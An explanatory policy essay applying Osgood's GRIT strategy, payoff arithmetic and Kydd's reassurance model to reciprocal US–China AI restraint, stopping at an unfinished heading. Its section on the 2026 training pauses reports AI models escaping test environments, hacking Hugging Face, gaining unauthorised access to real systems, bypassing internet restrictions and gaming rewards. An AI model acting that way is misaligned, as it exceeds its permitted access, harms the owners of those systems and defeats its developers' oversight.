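# Low-risk, reversible first steps toward reciprocal AI restraint between the United States and China

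## What a first step toward reciprocal restraint is

The United States and China are home to most developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each government worries about what the other might do with these models, and some officials and scientists in both countries worry about accidents. A first step toward reciprocal restraint is a move that one government makes alone, or both make together, before they trust each other, and that invites a further move in reply.

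The idea dates from the Cold War. Between 1959 and 1962 Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, developed a strategy in which one side announces small conciliatory acts, carries them out, and enlarges them if the rival reciprocates. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

### Why both sides keep racing

Even if the US and Chinese governments would both prefer a slower, safer AI race, each may keep racing because it does not know whether the other would take advantage of its restraint without reciprocating. Scholars of international relations call the wider problem the security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself makes its rival feel less safe, the rival responds, and both end up less secure although neither wanted a conflict. In *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, the political scientist Carla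 Freeman (2025) describes such a dilemma between Washington and Beijing, as each strengthens its deterrence against the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side values joint restraint at 3, racing while the other holds back at 2, racing together at 1, and holding back alone at 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect an average of 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above one half. Two governments that both rank joint restraint highest will therefore race if each sees a 40 per cent chance that the other will hold back.

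If the value of racing alone rises from 2 to 4, racing is worth 3*p* + 1. That exceeds the 3*p* that restraint is worth, whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust makes a single act of restraint worthwhile. Restraint can be worthwhile only if the two sides expect later rounds, because a side that races now loses the other's cooperation later. That incentive would disappear if racing could produce a lead large enough to end the contest.

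Much of the dispute is over which set of numbers fits AI. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that US policymakers had almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they see a "winner-takes-all race". His colleague Scott Kennedy told the paper that the Chinese see several races, most of them about putting AI to use across the economy. If Kennedy is right, Beijing has less to gain from a sudden sprint than Washington fears. Many Americans do not believe his account and suspect that the talk of applications hides a secret Chinese programme.

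Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Osgood described similar distrust during the Cold War. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he argued that every belligerent step drew a belligerent reply and confirmed each side's image of the other as a bogeyman. Negotiations looked futile in that atmosphere, but he was hopeful because two systems so ready to copy hostile moves might also copy peaceful ones.

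A first step is an attempt to raise *p* at low risk. A small step limits the damage if the rival turns out to be an exploiter, and it lets the mover learn from the rival's response before risking more. Making the step smaller does not in itself lower the threshold of one half, because the possible gain shrinks along with the possible loss.

### Osgood's rules

Osgood first proposed running an arms race in reverse in *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. He followed it with a monograph, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and a book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). In an arms race, each side acts without asking the other, each act provokes a reply, and the acts gradually get larger. Osgood's proposal kept this pattern but used it to lower tension instead of raising it.

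Osgood later restated the strategy as ten rules in the article *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983). In his arrangement, rules 1 to 4 protect the side that moves, rules 5 to 7 are meant to draw a reply, and rules 8 to 10 show that the moves are genuine.

1. Keep the capacity for unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Osgood regarded the deterrent as a secure base from which a state could afford limited risks.
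2. Keep the capacity to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response of fitting size. Begin in the regions of least tension and work toward the tensest.
3. Match the risk of each step to the replies so far. If the rival answers with a step of suitable size, the next can be larger; if not, it stays about as small as the last.
4. Vary the steps in kind and place. Repeated concessions in one field would weaken the mover there and leave the rival few ways to respond.
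5. Make the intention to reduce tension plain, and do not mix conciliation with threats, because each destroys the credibility of the other.
6. Announce each step publicly, some time ahead, as part of a declared policy. Do not open with a large and sudden concession, which the rival may take for weakness and answer with aggression.
7. Invite a reply in some form without prescribing it. An exact demand implies a threat, and Osgood thought that nothing softened an opponent so much as his own voluntary act.
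8. Carry out the announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
9. Continue for a considerable period even if no reply comes. Osgood compared this to pounding on a nail, and admitted that it raised the hackles of most military men.
10. Make each step as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible.

Osgood reconciled Rules 3 and 9, which can look contradictory, by having a side whose steps go unanswered keep taking steps without making them bigger. Its exposure at any one time therefore stays roughly constant.

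The list changed over the years. The 1962 book, as quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), also required that the rival be unable to predict a step's field, place or time before its announcement. The 1983 list has no such rule. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation scholar, notes that Osgood's ten criteria of 1980 put much more weight than his early ones on protecting the side that takes the step if the other side defects.

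In an AI version, the US government might announce in March that it will publish its methods for testing whether frontier models tend to escape human control. It would describe this as the first in a series of steps and invite China to respond in any field it chooses. It would publish the methods in June, as announced, even if China had not responded. If China had meanwhile named officials to receive warnings of AI accidents, the United States could take a more ambitious step in the autumn. Otherwise, it would take another step of about the same size.

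Osgood's rules fit AI imperfectly, and rule 1 fits worst. A nuclear power that halts one class of tests still has its missiles, and both sides know it. No stock of AI capability provides the same security. Many in Washington regard a lead in AI as the secure base, but a lead must be constantly maintained, partly through restrictions on what China can buy. Those restrictions conflict with rule 5. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. An American official could defend the timing under rule 1, since a country takes risks more easily from strength. A Chinese official could fairly call it the mixing of threat and conciliation that Osgood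 ruled out. Osgood's texts do not settle which of them is right, because he wrote about a base that already existed.

Another objection applies to any subject. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who points out that nothing in GRIT guarantees good behaviour once the stakes rise, and the temptation to cheat grows with each round. A patient exploiter would reciprocate the small steps faithfully and wait to cheat on a large one. Rule 3 offers limited protection because it uses past replies to justify greater risk. The objection is a reason not to rely on the sequence to continue by itself up to major limits on training. It is a much weaker objection to the opening moves, where cheating gains little.

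### How GRIT differs from tit for tat and from a treaty

Tit for tat means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. It punishes exploitation promptly, but two hostile players who only copy each other will stay hostile. Under GRIT, one side makes a friendly move without waiting for the other to make one, and explains it. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) programmed both strategies for a laboratory contest. Their GRIT player stated its general intent, announced its choices, and retaliated to some extent when exploited. A tit-for-tat player stops cooperating after one hostile move, while a player following Osgood's GRIT keeps offering small steps, even if some concessions go unreturned.

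With a treaty, the parties must settle on terms before anyone acts, so each has reason to wait for the other to concede. Osgood wrote that GRIT was "more like courtship than marriage", with each player watching the other, sometimes leading and sometimes following. He did not mean it to replace agreements, but thought it might give negotiations the momentum they otherwise lacked.

Still, governments can control what happens in a negotiation, which gives them a reason to prefer it. If they instead invite a reply of any kind, they may get one they do not want. The Clinton St. Quarterly, drawing on the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, recounts that the Kennedy administration's conciliatory moves in 1963 prompted Soviet initiatives that the administration felt obliged to match, and that it cooled toward the exchange partly for that reason.

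GRIT also differs from unilateral disarmament, though its critics often confused the two. The essay *Unilateral Initiatives* describes unilateral disarmament as total and rapid dismantling, whatever the opponent does. Under Osgood's GRIT, the side that moves first gives up only a little, and gives up more only when the other side responds.

### Official contacts since 2023

Washington and Beijing have so far dealt with AI mainly through summits and the talks around them.

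- **November 2023, Woodside, California.** Presidents Biden and Xi held what the Los Angeles Times calls the first high-level talks between the two countries on the dangers of AI, and authorised further diplomacy.
- **May 2024, Geneva.** A large American delegation raised the risk of runaway AI. The Chinese side treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended.
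- **November 2024, Lima.** Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026, Beijing.** President Trump visited Xi. Beforehand, officials discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel, after Mythos, a model by the US developer Anthropic with exceptional hacking abilities, had alarmed both capitals.
- **September 2026, Washington.** The White House announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would warrant its use. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.
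- **November 2026, Shenzhen.** Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Eighteen months passed between Lima and Beijing. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest until Mythos changed the mood. Freeman wrote in June 2025 that an acute scare, like the Cuban Missile Crisis, was among the things that had pushed the Cold War superpowers toward reassurance, and that US–China relations lacked one. Mythos was a much milder scare, but it seems to have had some of the same effect.

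All six meetings produced joint undertakings or talks rather than unilateral initiatives in Osgood's sense. None limited what either country may build or train.

### Restraint and confidence-building

A restraint measure limits what an actor builds, trains, deploys or does with AI, such as by pausing a training run. A confidence-building measure, such as a telephone line for reporting accidents, lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Freeman's proposals for US–China relations in general include both kinds. More predictable surveillance flights and readier use of military phone lines would help each side understand the other's actions, while an American decision not to expand missile defence in the Indo-Pacific would be a restraint measure.

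Most candidate first steps for AI are confidence-building measures, which do not slow the race but may stop an accident from turning into a crisis. They also give officials contacts and a shared vocabulary, without which a later limit would be hard to agree on or check. They are politically easier than a general limit on development. At Shenzhen, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), so Washington is not offering such a limit. The danger is that a government takes credit for a hotline and pursues no further restraint.

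Five candidates have the most behind them:

- A joint statement on nuclear weapons would commit both governments to leave decisions about nuclear use to humans. It is a restraint measure, though a narrow one, since it rules out a use of AI and leaves development untouched.
- An incident channel would let each government warn the other, quickly and through known officials, of a serious AI accident or attack.
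- Joint safety research would put scientists from both countries to work on shared problems, with topics chosen to avoid capability leakage, the transfer of knowledge or access that makes a rival's AI more powerful.
- Shared model testing would have the two countries compare methods for finding dangerous capabilities, and might lead to mutual recognition, in which each accepts safety test results produced in the other.
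- Company commitments would have developers in both countries make similar public promises about safety, which count as restraint only where a company undertakes to hold back a model that it could otherwise train or release.

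## Checking whether a step can be taken back

A rival could exploit any of these five candidate steps. Supporters of a step often answer that worry by calling it reversible, but a reversible step may not be recoverable. A step is reversible if the side that took it can undo it, as a laboratory undoes a pause by restarting its training runs. It is recoverable if that side can also regain its earlier position without unacceptable losses, even after the rival has exploited the step.

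A country that stopped all frontier training for a year could order it to resume in an afternoon, but might by then have fallen behind for good, so the ability to reverse a step does not guarantee recovery from its effects. A step that cannot be reversed can also carry little risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States could not take the designs back, but it had no wish to, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about weapons.

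For a first step, recoverability is what counts. Reversibility matters because it usually makes recovery cheaper.

### A test for any proposed step

Before committing itself, a government can ask five things about a step:

1. What act would undo it, and who has the power to order that act?
2. What would stay lost afterwards?
3. How long would the rival's exploitation go unnoticed, and how long would undoing the step then take?
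4. How much ground could the rival gain in that time?
5. Could the government live with that loss if it got nothing in return?

A step is suitable as a first move if the answer to the last question is yes. If a step can't be undone, how long discovery takes hardly matters. The government should assume that the rival will keep whatever it received and use it as it likes.

If the United States publishes its methods for testing whether models tend to escape human control, it cannot take them back. The step therefore passes this check only if the US government would be content for every Chinese laboratory to have the methods permanently. It might well be, since a Chinese model that escaped control could do damage in the United States.

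### What may stay lost

Ending a joint project does not take back the information it has already leaked. A rival that has learned a training method will still know it, and deleting a published file does not remove the copies others have made. Bucknall and colleagues describe several ways safety cooperation could leave a country worse off: it may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a follower catch up with the leader, or expose sensitive facts about national technology. How much a joint project leaks depends on its topic.

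Some disclosures are worth making even though they can't be taken back. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that both countries publish their latest research on controlling AI models and on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. It argued that even if the United States kept to the deal and China did not, Americans might still want Chinese laboratories to adopt some of the published practices, because these could make Chinese models less likely to escape control. This argument works for research that makes models safer without making them more capable, but it is weaker for techniques that do both.

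Releasing a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, is a clear example of a step that cannot be undone. The developer can remove the files from its own site but not from other people's computers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reported that OpenAI postponed one such release for further safety tests because it could not retract the weights later. Withholding weights is easy to reverse, because the developer can still publish them later.

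Stopping work is more like withholding weights than releasing them, because developers save a training run at intervals and can return to any saved checkpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A developer may also choose not to resume. In September OpenAI stopped a run in which an agent had got round its internet restrictions, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would never resume training that model.

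Staff usually stay through a short pause. During 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. An order to dissolve a research group would be harder to reverse, because its members would take their knowledge to other employers. Customers may leave sooner than staff. The Center for American Progress notes that US export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. Anthropic could sell them again afterwards, but a customer that had rebuilt its software around a competitor's model might not come back.

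Commitments differ in who must agree to end them. A company can rewrite its own policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. A president can usually revoke an executive order. Repealing a statute takes another vote of the legislature, and a treaty may require months of notice, during which the rival can keep exploiting it.

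The loss of political credit is the hardest to estimate. A leader who announces restraint and then has to abandon it looks duped, and will find a second step harder to propose. The embarrassment grows if the leader has already called such steps foolish. Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Announcing an end date at the start reduces the risk, because a step declared for 60 days can lapse without anyone having to admit that it failed.

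The five candidates look like this when set against the first two questions of the test:

| Candidate | How to undo it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on nuclear weapons | Disown it | Political credit |
| Incident channel | Stop using it | Whatever earlier warnings revealed |
| Joint safety research | End the project | Whatever the rival's scientists learned |
| Shared model testing | End the exchange | Knowledge of the tests and of weaknesses they exposed |
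| Company commitments | Withdraw them and resume work | Time, and perhaps customers |

### Counting the loss in days

Of these candidates, only a company's commitment to hold back a model costs much time at the frontier. A government can make a rough estimate of that cost with one line of arithmetic:

loss in days = share of frontier work stopped × (days until exploitation is noticed + days to restart)

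Frontier work here means the research and training that determine how fast a country's best models improve. Sending home a fifth of a company's staff might stop much more or much less than a fifth of this work. How soon a country notices that its rival is exploiting its restraint depends on intelligence gathering and on technical means of detecting the rival's training.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a country leads its rival by 120 days, and the rival keeps working at its usual speed. The country would need 45 days to notice that the rival was exploiting its restraint, and 15 more to return to full speed. If it cuts its frontier work by 20 per cent, it loses 0.2 × (45 + 15) = 12 days, or 10 per cent of its lead. If it halts the work, it loses all 60 days, or half of its lead.

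The estimate depends on a guess about how long detection takes. If exploitation took 90 days to notice instead of 45, the cut would shorten the lead by 21 days and the full halt would shorten it by 105, which is most of the lead. A fixed end date limits the loss if that guess is wrong. A 20 per cent cut that lapses after 30 days can shorten the lead by at most 0.2 × (30 + 15) = 9 days, even if nobody ever detects the exploitation.

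Lost days also add up. If a government follows Osgood's ninth rule and keeps going without a reply, four rounds at 12 days each would use up 48 days, or 40 per cent of the lead. The government therefore needs a limit on lost days for the whole sequence as well as for each step.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation values every day of work equally. That becomes doubtful once AI systems do much of the research on their own successors, which one leading laboratory has described as already under way, according to the Center for American Progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a small initial lead might then compound into a much larger one.

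Suppose instead that research doubles in speed once a country's models reach a certain level, and that the leader gets there 120 days before its rival. When the rival arrives, the leader has had 120 days at double speed, which puts it ahead by 240 days of progress at the old pace. If a halt had earlier delayed the leader by 60 days, it would be ahead by only 120. The halt still halves the lead, but each lost day now represents two days of progress at the old pace. If research later ran at four times the old speed, each would represent four. A government that could accept losing 60 days at today's pace might not accept losing 60 days at these higher speeds.

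The danger is greatest when the two countries are even at the start. The same 60-day halt would then let the rival reach the faster stage first, and the country that paused would end up 120 days of progress behind.

A delay also can't be measured as a percentage of a lead when the two countries are level. A country that is behind has to ask how much further behind a step would put it. For example, a cut that delayed China by 12 days would put it 132 days behind instead of 120. A government that expects the leader's advantage to become permanent might refuse to lose even a week. However, a follower can make up some lost time by studying what the leader has published or sold, which the leader cannot do.

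The arithmetic can also overstate the loss. People whose training runs have stopped do other useful work, some of which would have been necessary anyway. If a laboratory spends a pause building defences its next model would have needed, it recovers part of the lost time.

### How far ahead the United States is

In rejecting any slowdown, President Trump said that the United States is "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This is a political claim, and "a lot" is too vague to use in the calculation. Washington also accuses Chinese laboratories of copying more advanced American models, which implies that the United States is ahead but not by how much.

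Any estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on how it is measured. Comparing test scores on a given date gives a difference in points, which is hard to convert into days. Counting the months between an American model's release and the release of a Chinese model that matches its scores gives a time, but it describes a past gap and depends on the choice of tests.

Both methods also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and on 1 September it was still preparing the release. For at least 25 days, a comparison of public models would have missed a system that OpenAI considered a significant advance in cybersecurity over its previous one. In the invented example, 25 days is a fifth of the lead. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models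 too, so the methods could either overstate or understate the lead.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese laboratories distill American models on the scale that Washington alleges, their models could be only a few months behind in tests while their ability to advance without copying is further behind. An American pause might then slow China too, because its laboratories would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

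Because the size of the lead is so uncertain, it is prudent to choose a step that would be tolerable even if the lead were small. A full halt that set a country back 60 days would use up a quarter of a 240-day lead, half of a 120-day lead, and all of a 60-day lead. The 20 per cent cut would use up 5, 10 and 20 per cent. A government can therefore choose a modest cut without first settling how far ahead it is, whereas the case for a full halt depends on the size of its lead.

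### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests. Both companies paused part of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI announced its pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and described the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026). After an incident in September, OpenAI stopped work more broadly until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

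| Company | What stopped | For how long | What resumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work, under stricter controls | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The large run; some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September | OpenAI |
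| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning; some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring on 31 August | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use, but not the run that caused the incident | The Tribune |

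The 11 days are counted from the incident on 20 September. OpenAI did not announce the wider pause until 25 September, so some of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

Neither company said how many days or how much money it lost. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It estimated the computing needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used by the monitored models. This expense continues after a pause ends, so it should be counted in the cost of safer training, not the cost of pausing.

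As a crude comparison, if OpenAI had stopped all its frontier work for the two weeks in summer and the 11 days in September, it would have lost 25 days, about a fifth of the invented 120-day lead. Its smaller runs continued in the summer, which lowers the figure, but its largest run waited longer, which raises it.

Resuming normal work also took longer than the announced pauses suggest. After the July hack, OpenAI reviewed its stopped workloads one at a time, and on 18 August a significant number of those involving Astra were still on hold pending stronger security. A government that allows 15 days for a restart should therefore ask how long the slowest important work would take to resume. A laboratory that had stopped for diplomatic reasons would have less to repair and could probably restart faster than OpenAI did.

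A pause can set back a company without setting back its country as much. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its summer pause days after Anthropic had insisted that it had no need to slow down. The difference threatened to put the two companies on separate release schedules before their expected stock market listings. OpenAI risked falling behind Anthropic, but the United States kept much of its lead over China while either company kept working. By early September, Anthropic had become the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause (Nolan, 2026). An American step meant to impress Beijing would have to cover all the leading laboratories at once, so it would set the country back more than these pauses did.

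Both companies' experience shows that American laboratories can stop important work for weeks and then start it again. They had stopped and largely restarted by the time Bessent said a pause was impossible. This does not refute him, because he was talking about restraint that China might exploit, whereas the companies were responding to accidents and asked nothing of China.

### Whether such a step restrains anyone

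A pause that ends after 11 days raises the opposite worry, that a step so easily undone is hardly restraint. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, raised this concern in September. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) quotes her asking whether OpenAI would apply a superficial fix and resume as fast as possible, or find and fix the root cause.

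OpenAI made more than a superficial fix. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access before resuming training. It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the root cause. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

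Anthropic's experience better illustrates what a temporary stop can leave behind. In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults, such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could game, and put them back into use only after repairs. Some faulty environments still got through, but most of the benefits outlasted the freeze because Anthropic had required the repairs.

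A rival government would care less about such repairs than about how long the restraint will last. Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that are hard to escape. In their terms, a government ties its hands when it ensures that breaking a promise would leave it worse off, and it gives a foreclosure guarantee when it makes the feared act difficult or impossible. They discuss a US promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, a much bigger commitment than a training pause. They consider both the patient exploiter and a sincere government that later changes its mind or loses office. An easily reversed step does not protect the rival against either.

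The sceptics are right that a small pause restrains very little. With the invented numbers, a 20 per cent cut lasting 60 days delays the leader by 12 days, and Beijing would be foolish to relax because of it. But neither side needs to rely on an opening move for its security. The main use of such a move is to find out how the other side responds.

A government that wants its step to last longer can calculate how much more of its lead it would put at risk. If it promises 30 days' notice before ending the 20 per cent cut, the possible loss rises from 12 days to 0.2 × (45 + 30 + 15) = 18 days, or 15 per cent of the lead. With 180 days' notice, it rises to 48 days, or 40 per cent, which is a lot to risk before the rival has responded.

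## Making a cheap step believable

A step that sacrifices little is safe to take, but that also makes it easy to fake. If China cut its frontier training by a fifth for 30 days, American officials would ask whether a Chinese government determined to win the AI race would have done the same. It might well have, because the cut would delay its training by only a few days and could persuade Washington to make a longer one. The cut would therefore be poor evidence of good intentions, even if China had them.

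Scholars of international relations call an act that provides such evidence a costly signal, meaning that an actor with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating it. A government that means to keep its word can send this signal while giving up little, as long as a government that does not would have to give up a lot to take the same step.

### How far a step should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

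new belief = (prior × *a*) / (prior × *a* + (1 − prior) × *b*)

Here *a* is the chance that a trustworthy rival would take the step, and *b* is the chance that an exploiter would. A trustworthy rival is one that would rather return restraint than take advantage of it.

Suppose Washington estimates a 0.3 chance that Beijing is trustworthy (the numbers here are invented). If 90 per cent of trustworthy governments and 80 per cent of exploiters would take a certain step, seeing Beijing take it raises that estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 0.33. If only 20 per cent of exploiters would take it, the estimate rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. Trustworthy governments are equally likely to take the step in both cases, so the larger rise comes entirely from more exploiters declining it.

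Repeating cheap steps adds less evidence than their number suggests, because an exploiter that fakes one will usually fake the next for the same reason. Even if each step were independent evidence, it would take eight of the cheaper kind to raise belief above one half. Varying the steps, as Osgood advised, improves the odds that one of them will require something an exploiter would refuse to give up.

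A refusal can be more informative than an acceptance. If Beijing declined the low-risk step, belief would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.14), or about 0.18, whereas an acceptance would raise it only to 0.33. Low-risk steps are therefore more useful for identifying a hostile rival than for confirming a friendly one. But a government may also decline because its ministries disagree or because it misread the invitation, so a single refusal should get less weight than the formula gives it.

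### Kydd's model of reassurance

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd's central result is that two trustworthy governments can convince each other of their trustworthiness if such actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He used this idea to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restate the model as a game of two rounds. Each government knows its own type but not its rival's. In each round both choose, at the same moment, whether to hold back or race. Each then receives one of four payoffs:

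- *R*, the reward when both hold back;
- *T*, the temptation, for racing while the rival holds back;
- *P*, the punishment when both race;
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, for holding back while the rival races.

Every government prefers *P* to *S*. A trustworthy one also prefers *R* to *T*, while an exploiter prefers *T* to *R* and so races whenever only one round is left.

Take a trustworthy government in a single round. It puts the probability that its rival is trustworthy at *t*, and expects a trustworthy rival to hold back. Restraint is worth *tR* + (1 − *t*)*S* on average, and racing is worth *tT* + (1 − *t*)*P*. Restraint is at least as good when

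*t* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*))

The government loses *P* − *S* by trusting an exploiter and gains *R* − *T* by trusting a friend. With the payoffs from the earlier race example (*R* = 3, *T* = 2, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0), the threshold is again one half. If being exploited were much worse, say *S* = −3, the threshold would rise to 0.8.

A second round gives an exploiter a reason to hold back in the first. Let α be the first round's share of everything at stake. In the simplest case the exploiter is sure that its rival will hold back now, and will hold back again later only if the exploiter does so now. Racing at once gains it α(*T* − *R*). Waiting gains it (1 − α)(*T* − *P*) in the second round, when it betrays a rival that has come to trust it. It shows its hand early only if

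α(*T* − *R*) ≥ (1 − α)(*T* − *P*)

For an exploiter with *T* = 4, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, this means α ≥ 0.75. The first step would have to carry at least three quarters of the total stakes, so it would not be small.

This simple case is too pessimistic, because it assumes the exploiter is certain that its rival will hold back. In the game that Yoder and Haynes describe, the exploiter doesn't know its rival's type either, so it may fake restraint and end up holding back alone. The stakes needed to expose it therefore depend on *t*. If *t* is 0.3 and *S* is 0, faking lowers the exploiter's expected payoff by 0.3 × (4 − 3) + 0.7 × (1 − 0) = 1 for each unit of first-round stakes, and raises it by 0.3 × (4 − 1) = 0.9 for each unit of second-round stakes. The exploiter gives up faking once the first-round stakes are at least 0.9 times the second-round stakes, or about 47 per cent of the total.

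The first round's stakes also have an upper limit, because a trustworthy government will not risk too much. With *T* = 2, its net risk from holding back is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 per unit of first-round stakes, and its expected gain from later cooperation is 0.3 × (3 − 1) = 0.6 per unit of second-round stakes. It will hold back if the first round's stakes are at most 1.5 times the second's, or 60 per cent of the total. When the first round has between 47 and 60 per cent of the total stakes, trustworthy governments hold back and exploiters race, so restraint in that round is convincing.

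Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that such a range often exists. They argue that a hostile government could fake any step small enough for a frightened one to risk. Kydd replied that trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", though the step must be smaller the more they distrust each other.

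That reply depends on the payoffs. With the numbers above, the range closes once *t* falls below one sixth. At *t* = 0.1, an exploiter would fake any step worth less than 0.3 times the second round, while a trustworthy government would risk no step worth more than 0.25 times the second round. The exploiter is more eager to earn trust because it values a later betrayal at 4, while the trustworthy government values later cooperation at only 3. Kydd's condition then fails, and someone who believes that winning the AI race would bring enormous power should expect it to fail often.

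The model also assumes that each side can see what the other did in the first round, that types stay fixed, and that there are only two rounds. Governments can spread the stakes over many rounds, but a patient exploiter will keep cooperating while most of the stakes still lie ahead. A very small opening move therefore cannot prove good faith, though it can expose a rival that will not make even a small effort, and it can begin a sequence of steps with rising stakes. If Washington or Beijing wants stronger proof at the start, it has to find a step that an exploiter would lose more by taking than a trustworthy government would.

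### What happened when people played the game

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. In each game a computer paired two players and gave each a type. Both knew the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The money at stake in the first round ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the amount in the second. After seeing each other's first move, the players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

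The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth 0.2 times the second, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so the other player learned little from seeing one. When the first round was worth twice the second, they made nearly 85 per cent, but many trustworthy players then found cooperation too risky. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were between these two levels.

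Trustworthy players cooperated much less often than theory predicts. When the initial chance of having a trustworthy partner was one third, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. The model had predicted full cooperation for at least some of those stakes. A well-chosen first move did not fully overcome initial distrust.

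Students playing for a dollar are a weak guide to how the Politburo or the White House would behave. But the laboratory was a favourable setting because the players knew the odds, the payoffs and exactly what the other side had just done. American and Chinese officials know none of these with any confidence. The experiment is a reason to expect some honest overtures to fail, and to keep an opening move small enough that the country making it can absorb the failure.

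### Four ways to pay for credibility

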